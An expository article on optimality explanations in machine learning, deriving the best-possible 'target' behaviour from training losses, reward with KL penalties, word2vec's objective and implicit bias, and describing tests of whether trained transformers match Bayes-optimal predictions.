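# Optimality Explanations in Machine Learning

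## What an optimality explanation is and how it differs from a mechanistic one

An optimality explanation accounts for what an algorithm does by showing that its behaviour is, or comes close to, the best solution to the problem it was built or trained to solve. Biologists use such explanations for animal behaviour, economists for firms, and some psychologists for human memory and judgement. The method suits trained models unusually well because people always specify the quantity that training should lower or raise, even though they don't design the models' inner workings. That quantity is the objective, and the best solution for it is the target.

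A road journey takes 10 minutes on clear days and 50 minutes on jammed ones, and half of all days are jammed. A model trained on records of past journeys predicts 30 minutes, a time that no journey has ever taken. It does so because training scored its predictions by the squared loss, which is the square of the gap between the predicted and the actual time. A prediction of 10 has a loss of 0 on clear days and 1,600 on jammed ones, for an average of 800, and a prediction of 50 has the same average. A prediction of 30 is wrong by 20 minutes every day, so its average loss is 400, the lowest possible. The target is therefore 30, and a model that training has brought close to the target will predict about 30 whatever its internal numbers are.

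Real networks do the same. *Setting up for failure* (2025), a paper on errors in colour recall, describes a network trained on squared loss to match colour estimates that fell into two separate clusters. The network reproduced neither cluster and gave answers in between. The researchers had predicted this averaging from the loss, and they developed a different loss to avoid it.

### Training, loss and the other basic terms

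A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. A loss measures how bad an output is, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a set of examples. The simplest journey model has one weight, *w*, which is its prediction. Its average loss is (*w* − 30)² + 400, which has the slope 2(*w* − 30). Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves the weight slightly down the slope at each step. With a step size of 0.1, a weight that starts at 0 moves to 6, then 10.8, and continues towards 30. A weight that starts at 60 moves to 54, then 49.2, and also approaches 30. A neural network is a model built from layers of simple connected units. Training one can change billions of weights together, using a procedure called backpropagation to calculate the slope for each.

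Prior and posterior are the probabilities one gives to a hypothesis before and after seeing some data. Suppose a camera at the first junction shows a queue on nine jammed days out of ten and on one clear day out of ten. If the prior probability of a jam is one half, seeing a queue raises it to a posterior of nine tenths, because queues are nine times as common on jammed days as on clear ones. The best prediction under squared loss is then 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 46 minutes, compared with 14 minutes if there is no queue.

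A model can predict 46 without calculating a posterior. It could instead store one number for "queue" and another for "no queue". *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) draws this distinction for human reasoning. Bayes' rule, the formula that turns priors into posteriors, can describe the best solution to a problem, or it can be a hypothesis about the steps a person goes through, and evidence for the first use is not evidence for the second.

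Some systems choose actions instead of making predictions. Their objective is usually a reward, a number that training is meant to increase. They learn a policy, which is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. Suppose a navigation agent chooses between the main road and a side road that always takes 25 minutes, and its reward falls by one for every minute of travel. Without the camera, the best policy is always to take the side road, because the main road takes 30 minutes on average. With the camera, the best policy is to take the main road when the junction is empty and the side road otherwise.

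### The form of the explanation

Three things fix a target: the objective, the data and the limits on what the system can do or know. For a predictor trained on a loss *L*, the target can be written as

*f*\* = the function *f* in *F* with the lowest average of *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)

where *x* is the input, *y* is the true outcome, the average runs over the data, and *F* is the set of functions that the limits allow. For an agent, the highest expected reward takes the place of the lowest average loss. A change in any of the three can move the target. If jams come on only one day in four, the best prediction without a camera falls from 30 to 20. The camera itself removes a limit on information, and 30 gives way to 46 or 14. A loss that counts only exact hits would make 30 the wrong choice altogether (how to derive targets from losses in general is a longer matter).

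A derivation of this kind shows what would be best, but not yet why the system does it. In *Moving Beyond Causes*, the philosopher Collin Rice (2013) argues that in biology, a proof that some strategy is the best available is "insufficient to provide a satisfactory explanation". One also needs grounds for expecting the system to arrive at the best strategy, which Rice calls optimization assumptions. These are easy to supply for the one-weight journey model, because gradient descent leads to 30 from any starting point. If a programmer had typed in 30 as a default value, the output would match the target just as well, but the squared loss would not explain why. For a large network, there is seldom a proof that training gets close to the target, so someone has to check whether it does.

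In a full optimality explanation, a system behaves as it does because its objective, data and limits make that behaviour the best one, and training pushes the system towards the best behaviour. Tests must also show that the system got close, but it need not be exactly optimal. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the ideal solution is useful even for a system that only roughly approximates it, because the system's deviations show where another kind of explanation is needed.

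### Two sorting algorithms and the mechanistic alternative

A mechanistic explanation explains how a system's parts and their operations produce its behaviour. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, takes the idea from the philosophy of biology and neuroscience and divides the work into stages. The investigator splits the system into parts and operations, finds out which part performs which operation, and may then reassemble them into a model of the whole. In a neural network, the parts might be single units, layers, or circuits, which are groups of units that turn simpler features into more complex ones. Rabiza's example is an OpenAI study of the circuit that detects curves in an image classifier. The researchers set out to work out the circuit's algorithm in terms a human can follow and then build it into a new network from scratch.

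Sorting shows how different the two kinds of explanation can be. Bubble sort goes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Quick sort picks one item, puts smaller items on one side of it and larger items on the other, then does the same within each part. Given the same shuffled deck of cards, both return the same ordered deck. The target, a correctly sorted list, explains why the outputs agree and why each card ends up where it does. That explanation doesn't require reading either program, provided both are known to be correct.

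Quicksort and bubble sort have the same target, a sorted list, so the target doesn't explain their running times. David Ackley quick-sorted a billion items on a laptop in under ten minutes. A bubble sort of the same list would need a billion billion comparisons and take years, as he points out in *Beyond efficiency* (2013).

An optimality explanation also fails to explain what happens when something breaks. Ackley had several algorithms sort 52 cards using a comparison component that gave a random answer one time in ten. He scored each result by how far the cards lay from their proper places, from 0 for a perfect deck to 1,352 for the worst. Bubble sort had the smallest average error over 1,000 decks. Ackley then made the component also repeat its last answer half the time. Bubble sort's error rose to nearly 90, while the errors of two fast methods, quick sort and merge sort, passed 550 and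 650 respectively. Bubble sort did better because it moves a card one place at a time and compares the same cards repeatedly, so later comparisons repair many earlier mistakes. The fast methods often move a card a long way based on one comparison.

*Robustness versus Performance in Sorting and Tournament Algorithms* (2009) compares six standard sorting algorithms under faulty comparisons. It finds a general trade-off between accuracy and the number of comparisons, but it also finds that the way an algorithm sorts can make it more or less robust, so efficiency alone does not explain robustness.

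The objective can also include speed. With a penalty for each comparison, quick sort does better than bubble sort on long lists, which explains why programmers prefer it. But the steps of the program and the list it received still determine how many comparisons a given run takes.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An account of a network is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. For example, describing a bubble sort program as quick sort is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks by their internal causal steps, requires explanatory faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast such explanations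 with telic ones, which cite a purpose or function, such as explaining the heart by its job of pumping blood. An optimality explanation is partly telic, since it starts from what the system is for. It adds a target that one can calculate and compare with the system's behaviour, and a process, training, that leads towards the target.

The target still helps explain a model's behavior when we already know the mechanism. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) notes that someone who has found out how a brain works can still wonder why it works that way and not another. A complete list of the multiplications inside the journey model would show how it computes 30, but not that 30 is the average of 10 and 50, or that a retrained model would predict 20 if jams became rarer.

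| Question | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|
| Why does the journey model predict 30, when no journey takes 30 minutes? | Target |
| What would it predict after retraining on data with fewer jams? | Target |
| Which weights produce the 30, and what happens if someone alters one of them? | Mechanism |
| Why do bubble sort and quick sort return the same list? | Target |
| Why does quick sort finish sooner, and why do faulty comparisons harm it more? | Mechanism |

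### Where the idea comes from

The distinction comes mostly from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in 1982 that an information-processing system needs explaining at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution looks like. The algorithmic level covers which representations and steps approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers how a physical device carries them out. Marr compared this to bird flight, which nobody could understand by studying only feathers, because explaining the shape of a wing requires aerodynamics. Optimality explanations belong to the computational level and mechanistic ones to the other two. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) turns the levels into questions about what a program does, why, how and where, and matches each question to the people who ask it. For example, a bank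 teller needs to know what goes into and comes out of a system that scores loan applicants, while the engineer who has to improve the system needs to know the internal variables that lead from one to the other.

Psychology supplied a procedure for optimality explanations, which John R. Anderson named rational analysis in 1990. The investigator specifies the goals of the mind, models the environment to which it has adapted, and makes as few assumptions as possible about computational limits. The investigator then derives the best behaviour, compares it with experiments, and revises the assumptions if the predictions fail. According to Anderson, in *Is human cognition adaptive?* (1991, online 2011), the predictions come from the statistics of the environment rather than from assumptions about how the mind is built. An analysis of memory, for instance, uses how often and how recently people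 have needed a given fact to predict how easily they should recall it. The first step is the hardest to justify, because nobody knows for certain what a human faculty is for. Critics also complain that a theorist can invent an environment to fit the data. Ku and colleagues observe that AI researchers can specify the goal more easily, since humans write the training objective explicitly.

Evolutionary biology has the longest record of numerical tests of optimality explanations. Rice recounts G. A. Parker's study of dung flies, whose males copulate for 36 minutes on average. A longer copulation fertilises more eggs, with diminishing returns, but delays the search for the next female. Parker measured the time a male spends searching and guarding, which averaged 156 minutes, and the curve relating copulation time to eggs fertilised. The calculated duration that maximises eggs fertilised per minute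 over the whole cycle was 41 minutes, five more than the observed average. The objective was eggs fertilised per minute, and the limits were the 156 minutes and the curve. Natural selection has the role that training has in machine learning.

Rice's second example is R. A. Fisher's 1930 explanation of why so many species have equal numbers of males and females. If males are scarce, a son has better mating prospects than a daughter, so parents of sons have more grandchildren and males become more common. If females are scarce, the reverse happens. As long as sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, selection stops favouring either sex only when males and females are equally common. Because the argument ignores mechanism, it holds whatever the starting ratio was and whichever path the population took. Similarly, the one-weight journey model reaches 30 whether it starts at 0 or 60.

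Philosophers disagree about whether optimality explanations are causal. Rice holds that many optimality models explain without representing causes accurately. *Optimality Explanations* (Rice, 2012) describes another reading, in which they are causal explanations that leave out some of the causes. Târziu, in *Some Concerns Regarding Explanatory Pluralism*, sees serious problems in the non-causal view. The disagreement matters less for trained models, because the loss is part of the program that computes every change to the weights. A researcher can replace the loss, train again and see whether the behaviour changes.

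### Nora's rejection

In *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies the idea to decisions about people. In her example, a competent candidate called Nora applies for a job at a company that uses a neural network to predict applicants' performance from their CVs. The network recommends rejecting her, and she wants to know why. Most methods of explainable AI would point to features of her CV, or to a similar applicant who fared differently. Kasirzadeh argues that this leaves out the design of the system. The network was trained to minimise a particular loss, chosen to serve criteria such as a low probability of quitting. A different loss could have produced a different output, so the choice of loss "partially determines why Nora is rejected" and therefore partially explains the rejection.

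Some invented figures help to test this. Suppose the company's records show that 40 per cent of applicants with short previous jobs quit within a year, against 15 per cent of those with long ones, and that the training loss is 3 for hiring someone who quits and 1 for rejecting someone who would have stayed. If *p* is the probability of quitting, the expected loss is 3*p* for hiring and 1 − *p* for rejecting, so the best rule rejects everyone with a *p* above one quarter. Nora, whose previous jobs were short, has a *p* of 0.40, so the rule rejects her. If both penalties were 1, the threshold would rise to one half and Nora would get the job. The loss therefore made a difference to the decision, as Kasirzadeh says it can.

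But Nora may well have been asking why she was rejected when Aron was hired. Aron is another applicant in Kasirzadeh's example, and his CV is very similar to Nora's except that he stayed longer in his jobs. The same loss applied to both of them, so it cannot by itself explain the different outcomes. The answer also needs the features on which they differ and the data that tied short jobs to quitting. With these added, the target does explain the contrast, because the best rule for this loss and these records accepts a *p* of 0.15 and rejects a *p* of 0.40. Kasirzadeh's proposal still holds in this form, and she claims only a partial explanation. She lists optimality facts among six kinds of explanation that complement one another, alongside facts about the training data and about the features that represent each applicant.

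Even the fuller answer is about a group. Six in ten applicants with Nora's record would have stayed, but the target doesn't show whether she would have. Kasirzadeh concedes that statistical inferences are about the behaviour of groups, and she leaves open how a highly probable outcome could justify a decision about one person.

The network that read Nora's CV may also differ from the target. Training lowers the average loss, and a network can come very close to the lowest possible average while predicting badly for a rare kind of applicant. Suppose a network is trained with squared loss to predict the probability that an applicant will quit, and its prediction is wrong by 0.5 for one applicant in a thousand. That error is large enough to make an excellent prospect look hopeless, but it adds only 0.25 divided by 1,000, or 0.00025, to the average loss, which hardly anyone would notice. If Nora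 is that applicant, the network rejected her because it missed the target in her case, and the explanation for her rejection has to come from what the network did with her CV.

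## Deriving the target from the training objective

Deriving a target means writing down the objective, the data and the limits, then finding the best solution that the limits allow. For predictors, the last step is often easier than it sounds. If the limits allow every function, the prediction for one input doesn't restrict the prediction for any other, so one can handle each input separately and find the prediction with the lowest average loss over the outcomes that follow that input.

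### Squared, absolute and log loss

For example, a journey by road might take 10 minutes on 40 per cent of days, 20 minutes on 30 per cent and 50 minutes on the other 30 per cent. The model has no camera and must give one number, *c*.

Under squared loss, the average loss of a prediction *c* is (*c* − *m*)² + *v*, where *m* is the mean journey time and *v* is the variance, the average squared gap between the times and their mean. The prediction affects only the first term, so the best *c* is the mean, 25 minutes. With a camera, the same argument applies separately to the days with a queue and the days without one. The target is therefore the conditional mean, the average outcome among cases that share an input. The earlier figures of 46 and 14 minutes were conditional means.

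Absolute loss is the size of the gap, without squaring it. Raising *c* by a minute adds a minute to the loss for every day with a value of *c* or less, and subtracts a minute for every day with a value at least a minute above *c*. Raising *c* lowers the average loss as long as more than half of the days lie above it, so the target is the median. Here, predicting the median of 20 minutes gives an average loss of 13, compared with 15 for predicting either 10 or 25.

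Log loss applies to models that output probabilities. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If jams occur with probability *q* and the model gives them probability *p*, the average loss is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*). Its slope is zero only where *p* equals *q*, so the model does best by reporting the true probability. The general version uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

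KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = the sum over outcomes *y* of *q*(*y*) log(*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*))

This quantity is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The average log loss equals KL(*q* ‖ *p*) plus a term that depends only on *q*, so the target is *q*. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, applies this to supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model trains on example answers. The target of this training is the model in the available family with the smallest KL divergence from the distribution that produced the answers.

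| Loss | Target | Best output for this road |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | Conditional mean | 25 minutes |
| Absolute | Conditional median | 20 minutes |
| One for any miss, zero for an exact hit | Most common outcome | 10 minutes |
| Log | Conditional probabilities | 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 |

Models trained on identical records can thus disagree by 15 minutes while each gives the best answer under its own loss.

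### Sequence models and the posterior predictive

A language model is trained with log loss to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Its target is therefore the conditional probability of each possible next token, given the text so far.

Suppose half the training sequences record flips of a fair coin and half record flips of a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The sequences are not labeled by coin. Of 2,000 sequences, about 1,060 begin with two heads: 810 from the bent coin and 250 from the fair one. About 854 of those continue with a third head. The target probability of heads after two heads is therefore 854/1,060, or about 0.806, although neither coin lands heads with that probability.

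Bayes' rule gives the same number. Two heads raise the probability of the bent coin from 0.5 to 0.764, and 0.764 × 0.9 + 0.236 × 0.5 = 0.806. In general,

P(next token | tokens so far) = the sum over sources *s* of P(*s* | tokens so far) × P(next token | *s*, tokens so far)

This is the posterior predictive distribution, which is the Bayes-optimal predictor under log loss. It averages the predictions of all the sources, weighting each by its source's posterior probability. The prior is each source's share of the training data.

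*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) studies transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on sequences of this kind. In one set-up, each sequence comes from a coin with a different bias, and all biases are equally likely. After 5 heads in 32 flips, the target probability of another head is 6/34, or 0.176. This is higher than the raw frequency of 5/32, or 0.156, because the prior pulls the estimate towards one half.

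The same derivation offers an explanation of in-context learning, in which a trained model adapts to examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. A model that uses the earlier flips to work out which coin it faces has a lower log loss than one that always answers 0.7, the overall share of heads. But Aswadi and colleagues note that a transformer's predictions match the posterior predictive only in an idealised limit of unlimited data, sufficient capacity and perfect optimisation. Fan describes one way a real transformer can miss this target. If the order of the examples carries no information, the target ignores order, but a transformer processes positions and may give a different answer when the order changes.

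### Reward with a KL penalty

After learning to predict text, a language model often goes through a second stage of training, in which its answers receive a score called the reward. The reward may come from a program that checks solutions, or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Training on human preferences is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

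If the objective were only the average reward, the target would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, so a model asked for a story would tell the same one every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write π₀ for the starting distribution over answers, π for the new one and *r*(*y*) for the reward of answer *y*. The objective becomes

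(average reward under π) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β is a positive number that sets the price of moving. The target is

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, multiply each starting probability by exp(reward/β) and renormalise.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that the proof needs only the fact that KL divergence is never negative. Taking logarithms of the formula for π\* and rearranging gives

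*r*(*y*) = β [log π\*(*y*) − log π₀(*y*) + log *Z*]

Substituting this into the objective cancels the terms in π₀ and leaves β log *Z* − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is at most zero and reaches zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum.

Suppose a model starts by giving answer A with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3, and A has reward 0 and B has reward 1. At β = 0.5, the factor for A is 1 and the factor for B is exp(2), or about 7.39. Multiplying the starting probabilities by these factors gives 0.7 for A and 2.217 for B, so after renormalising B has a probability of about 0.76. The objective is then 0.535, compared with 0.300 for keeping the starting distribution and 0.398 for always answering B. At β = 0.1, the factor for B is exp(10), about 22,000, and its probability rises to about 0.9999.

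Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, in which the starting model is the prior, exp(*r*/β) acts as the evidence, and the target is the posterior. They argue that this explains why penalised models stay fluent and varied. The formula supports their argument on one point, since two answers with the same reward keep their original ratio however small β is. An answer with a starting probability of zero also stays at zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how, as β approaches 0, the target concentrates on the highest-reward answers among those with nonzero starting probability. The target of reward training therefore depends on the earlier training as well as on the reward.

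Some developers reset the penalty during training, so that it measures distance from the current model instead of the original one. If each round reached its target, the rewards would accumulate, and *k* rounds at β would have the same target as a single round at β/*k*. In the example, five rounds at 0.5 would give B the same 0.9999 as one round at 0.1. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports this equivalence in the reward model's scores. But the true reward, which the reward model only approximates, was significantly higher with resets. The shared target cannot explain that difference, so the paper offers an explanation based on the dynamics of training.

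### What word2vec was computing

Word embeddings are a historical case where a derivation of this kind explained a method that people were already using. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released word2vec, a program that learned embeddings from raw text. Its vectors could complete analogies by arithmetic. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector close to the one for "queen". The program was very popular, but few people understood what it was optimising.

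Word2vec's most common version trains on pairs of a word and a nearby context word. For each real pair, the program makes *k* fake ones by drawing context words at random. It then adjusts the word and context vectors to predict which pairs are real, using log loss. The predicted probability that a pair is real is 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)), where *x* is the dot product of the pair's two vectors.

In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) solved for the best *x*. Their answer follows quickly from the result for log loss. The target probability is the fraction of a pair's appearances that are real, so the best *x* is the logarithm of the ratio of real to fake appearances. Suppose a text yields a million pairs. "Snow" is the word in 1,000 of them, "cold" is the context in 2,000, and the two appear together in 40. Random pairing would produce about 2 joint appearances,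 so with *k* = 5 the program makes about 10 fake copies. The best *x* is then log(40/10), or 1.39.

In general, the best *x* for a word *w* and a context *c* is

log [P(*w*, *c*) / (P(*w*) P(*c*))] − log *k*

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which linguists had used since 1990 to compare how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. Word2vec was therefore performing matrix factorisation, approximating a large table of PMI values, shifted down by log *k*, as the product of two smaller tables of vectors.

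The derivation assumes that the vectors are long enough for every dot product to take its best value independently. Levy and Goldberg trained on English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words and vectors of at most 1,000 numbers, so the assumption failed. With *k* = 1, word2vec's loss was 31.4 per cent above the optimum for vectors of length 100 and 7.4 per cent above it for length 1,000. They also built a table of shifted PMI values with the negative ones set to zero, which came within 0.0001 per cent of the optimum. Despite being closer to the optimum, the table behaved differently from word2vec on grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", where its best version scored 46.6 per cent and word2vec scored 62.7 per cent.

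The derivation was missing the limit on vector length. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) trained word2vec with a 10,000-word vocabulary and vectors of length 200, and it solved 68.0 per cent of a standard set of analogies. Vectors of the same length solved only 8.4 per cent when they were computed as the closest approximation to the full PMI table, which is the obvious way to account for the limit.

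They fail because PMI is minus infinity for words that never occur together and very negative for some that rarely do, so a least-squares approximation uses most of its capacity to fit those pairs. Karkada and colleagues instead replaced the loss with an approximation that is accurate for small dot products, then solved for the best vectors of the permitted length. The table to approximate then contains, for each pair, the difference between the real and chance frequencies divided by their average. With equal weight on real and random pairs, every entry lies between −2 and 2. The entry for "snow" and "cold" is 1.81, whereas their PMI is 3.00, and the entry for a pair that never occurs is −2. Vectors computed directly from this table solved 66.3 per cent of the analogies, almost as many as word2vec.

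The PMI table and the new table barely differ for most weakly associated words. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) expands PMI in powers of the new quantity and finds that the first correction is third-order. For a pair that occurs 10 per cent more often than chance, both quantities are about 0.095. The new table's success therefore depends on the extreme entries, which matter only because the vectors are short.

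### Population, empirical and constrained optima

The word "optimum" can refer to three different solutions. The population optimum is the best solution when the objective is averaged over the whole data distribution. The empirical optimum is the best solution on the finite training set. A constrained optimum is the best solution within some limit, and it can be defined for either the population or the training set.

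Suppose a journey model receives the date and is trained on the original road, where the journey takes 10 minutes on half the days and 50 on the other half. The date doesn't affect traffic, so the population optimum is 30 minutes for every date. The empirical optimum predicts the recorded time for each date in the training set, which gives a loss of zero, and its predictions for all other dates can be anything. If the model must give the same answer for every date, the constrained empirical optimum is the average of the recorded times, which would be 34 minutes if 60 of 100 recorded days happened to be jammed.

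Confusing the first two can lead us to credit minimisation for a prediction that minimisation would have ruled out. If a flexible model predicts 30 for every date, its training loss is about 400 when it could have been zero. The model therefore does not predict 30 because training minimised the loss it actually used. Something else, such as a limit on the model or the way training proceeds, has to explain why it stayed near the population optimum. Diffusion models, a type of image generator, raise the same problem, because the ideal solution on a finite training set can only reproduce the training images. Aswadi and colleagues largely avoid the problem by generating new sequences at every training step, so that no sequence appears twice.

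As with word2vec, someone working with rewards can mistake an unconstrained optimum for a constrained one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) considers a checker that gives 1 to valid answers and 0 to invalid ones. As β shrinks, the KL-penalised target for a model with no limits on it approaches the starting model with the invalid answers filtered out. In an example with five possible answers, the probabilities of the three valid ones rise from 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

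A real network may be unable to represent that distribution. Suppose it can represent only two policies. The first is valid 93 per cent of the time and keeps the original proportions among the valid answers. The second is valid 98 per cent of the time but gives the same answer 88 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1 the first policy scores higher, 0.886 against 0.858. Below a β of about 0.064, the second scores higher because its extra validity outweighs the penalty. Lowering β therefore moves the unconstrained optimum towards the varied, filtered model but moves this constrained optimum towards repetition. Dymetman proposes this mechanism as an explanation for the common finding that models trained with checkers succeed more often than the starting model on a single attempt at a problem, but may solve fewer problems over many attempts.

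### When the objective leaves the target open

Some objectives have many best solutions. In the two-outcome road example, every prediction from 10 to 50 has the same average absolute loss, 20. Similarly, any mixture of valid answers maximizes a checker's reward if there is no KL penalty. Large networks are especially likely to have many best solutions because they often have more weights than there are training examples.

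The smallest case has two weights and one example. A model predicts *w*₁ + *w*₂, the correct answer is 2, and the loss is (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 2)². Every point on the line *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2 has zero loss, including (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−5, 7), so the objective does not distinguish between them.

Gradient descent nevertheless converges to one solution, which depends on the starting weights. The slope of the loss is 2(*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 2) for both weights, so both always move by the same amount. From (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, they go to (0.4, 0.4), then (0.64, 0.64), and approach (1, 1). From (0, 1) they approach (0.5, 1.5), because the difference between them never changes. Both solutions fit the training example perfectly, but on an input that uses only the first weight, the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 0.5.

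This is implicit bias, a preference among equally good solutions that comes from the training procedure rather than the objective. It is one source of a learner's inductive bias. For linear models with squared loss, the preference can be stated exactly. As *Direction Matters* (2020) explains, every step of gradient descent is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights never move in a direction that the data don't span. If training reaches zero loss, it ends at the zero-loss solution closest to its starting point. When training starts from zero, this is the solution with the smallest norm, or distance from the origin. In the two-weight model, that solution is (1, 1), with a norm of 1.41, while (2, 0) has a norm of 2. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) gives the general theorem, which requires a small enough step size and a suitable starting point.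 *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) stresses that the starting point produces this preference without any penalty on large weights in the loss.

An optimality explanation can account for the result by adding a second objective, so that training finds the lowest-loss solution nearest the start. But the second objective depends on how the programmer wrote the model. Suppose the model predicts 2*w*₁ + *w*₂, and the correct answer is again 2. Ordinary gradient descent from zero reaches (0.8, 0.4), the closest fitting point. If each weight is replaced by a product of two trainable factors, the loss and the predictions that the model can make stay the same. *High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Implicit Regularization* (2019) finds that, under suitable conditions on the data, gradient descent from near zero then tends towards the fitting solution with the smallest sum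 of absolute weights, which here is (1, 0). The slope for each factor contains the other factor, so small weights grow in proportion to their size. The first weight grows faster because it counts double, and it removes most of the error before the second has moved far from zero. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) develops a general theory for a class of such rewritings.

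The target can also depend on how the model was trained. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) studied how to recover a matrix from a small number of measurements, a problem with many exact solutions. Gradient descent tended to find solutions with a low nuclear norm, a measure that is usually small for matrices with few independent rows or columns. It did not always find the solution with the lowest norm, and the result varied with the step size and starting point. The paper argues that training reaches the minimum exactly only as the starting weights approach zero and the steps become small enough. Anyone who explains a matrix model's behaviour by its low nuclear norm therefore needs to know its starting weights and step size.

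## Testing whether a trained model matches its target

A derivation shows what a model should do if training succeeded. Finding out whether it did succeed takes inputs on which the target and the plausible alternatives give different answers. This is easiest with artificial data, because whoever writes the program that generates the data can also calculate the best prediction. A test has five steps:

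1. Choose a source, meaning a random process that generates the training data, with a target simple enough to compute.
2. Name some rival predictors, such as a cruder rule or the same rule with a different prior.
3. Pick inputs on which the target and the rivals disagree.
4. Measure the gap between the model and the target.
5. Repeat the measurement outside the training conditions, still computing the target from the training source.

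*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) adds that the source should be too varied for a network to memorise. Otherwise a good score could come from memorised patterns instead of the calculation under test.

### Two coins

Suppose one model trains on coins that land heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, both equally common. Another trains on coins whose probability of heads, or bias, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After *h* heads in *n* flips, the target probabilities of another head are

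two-point prior: 0.2 + 0.6/(1 + 4^(*n* − 2*h*))

uniform prior: (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

One head in one flip raises the probability of the 0.8 coin to 0.8, so the two-point target is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The uniform target is about 0.67, so a network that outputs about 0.67 could have learned either prior. After ten heads in ten flips, the two-point target is 0.80 and the uniform target is 0.92, because the two-point prior includes no coin with a bias above 0.8.

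| Flips so far | Two-point target | Uniform target | Raw frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 5 heads in 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 heads in 10 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 10 heads in 10 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The best test input depends on which alternative to the target we want to rule out. A sequence with six heads in ten flips separates the two priors well, but it barely separates the target under the uniform prior from the raw frequency of heads.

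KL divergence measures the disagreement, in bits if the logarithms are base 2. On the two-point coins, a model that used the uniform prior would lose an average of 0.0006 bits on the flip after one head and 0.095 bits on the flip after ten heads in a row, about 160 times as much.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, ran this comparison with two small transformers, one for each prior. They scored both on the same sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 flips, the two-point model's loss was 2.293 bits lower than the uniform model's. The losses of the two exact targets differed by 2.290 bits on those sequences.

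### Measuring the gap in bits

When the test sequences come from the training source, the gap at a given position is

gap = average of log₂(target's probability for the actual next token / model's probability for it)

This average is KL(target ‖ model), the part of the training loss that better training could still remove. Feder and Urbanke report it alongside the regret, which is the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the hidden facts about the sequence, such as the coin's bias. Even the target has some regret, because a short sequence isn't enough to determine those facts. A model's regret is the target's regret plus this KL divergence.

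Their other five sources are Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. In a product source, each of the 64 tokens stands for a row and column on an 8-by-8 grid. The next row depends only on the current row, and the next column only on the current column. A predictor that uses this structure has 112 free probabilities to estimate, while one that treats the tokens as unrelated has 4,032.

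The hidden-encoding source uses a smaller 2 × 8 board and reassigns tokens to squares for every sequence, so the model has to infer from the sequence which tokens share a row or column. To compute the target, Feder and Urbanke summed over all 259,459,200 distinct assignments.

In the shared-base source, a hidden popularity ranking of 64 tokens affects which token follows each one, so the transitions out of one token give information about the transitions out of the others. The uniform-base source is a control with no ranking. In pooled training, each sequence comes from one of the three 64-token families, with no label indicating which.

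The 64-token sources also have a concentration level, which goes up to 8 and varies between sequences. At higher levels, only a few tokens are likely to follow any given token. (Feder and Urbanke call this the depth of the source, which has nothing to do with the number of layers in the network.)

| Source | Largest gap, 2 layers | Largest gap, bigger model |
|---|---|---|
| Product, known encoding | 0.124 | 0.049 (4 layers) |
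| Product, hidden encoding | 0.13 | 0.025 (8 layers) |
| Uniform base | 0.087 | 0.041 (4 layers) |
| Shared base | 0.220 | 0.007 (8 layers) |
| Pooled, first four tokens | 0.020 | 0.008 (4 layers) |

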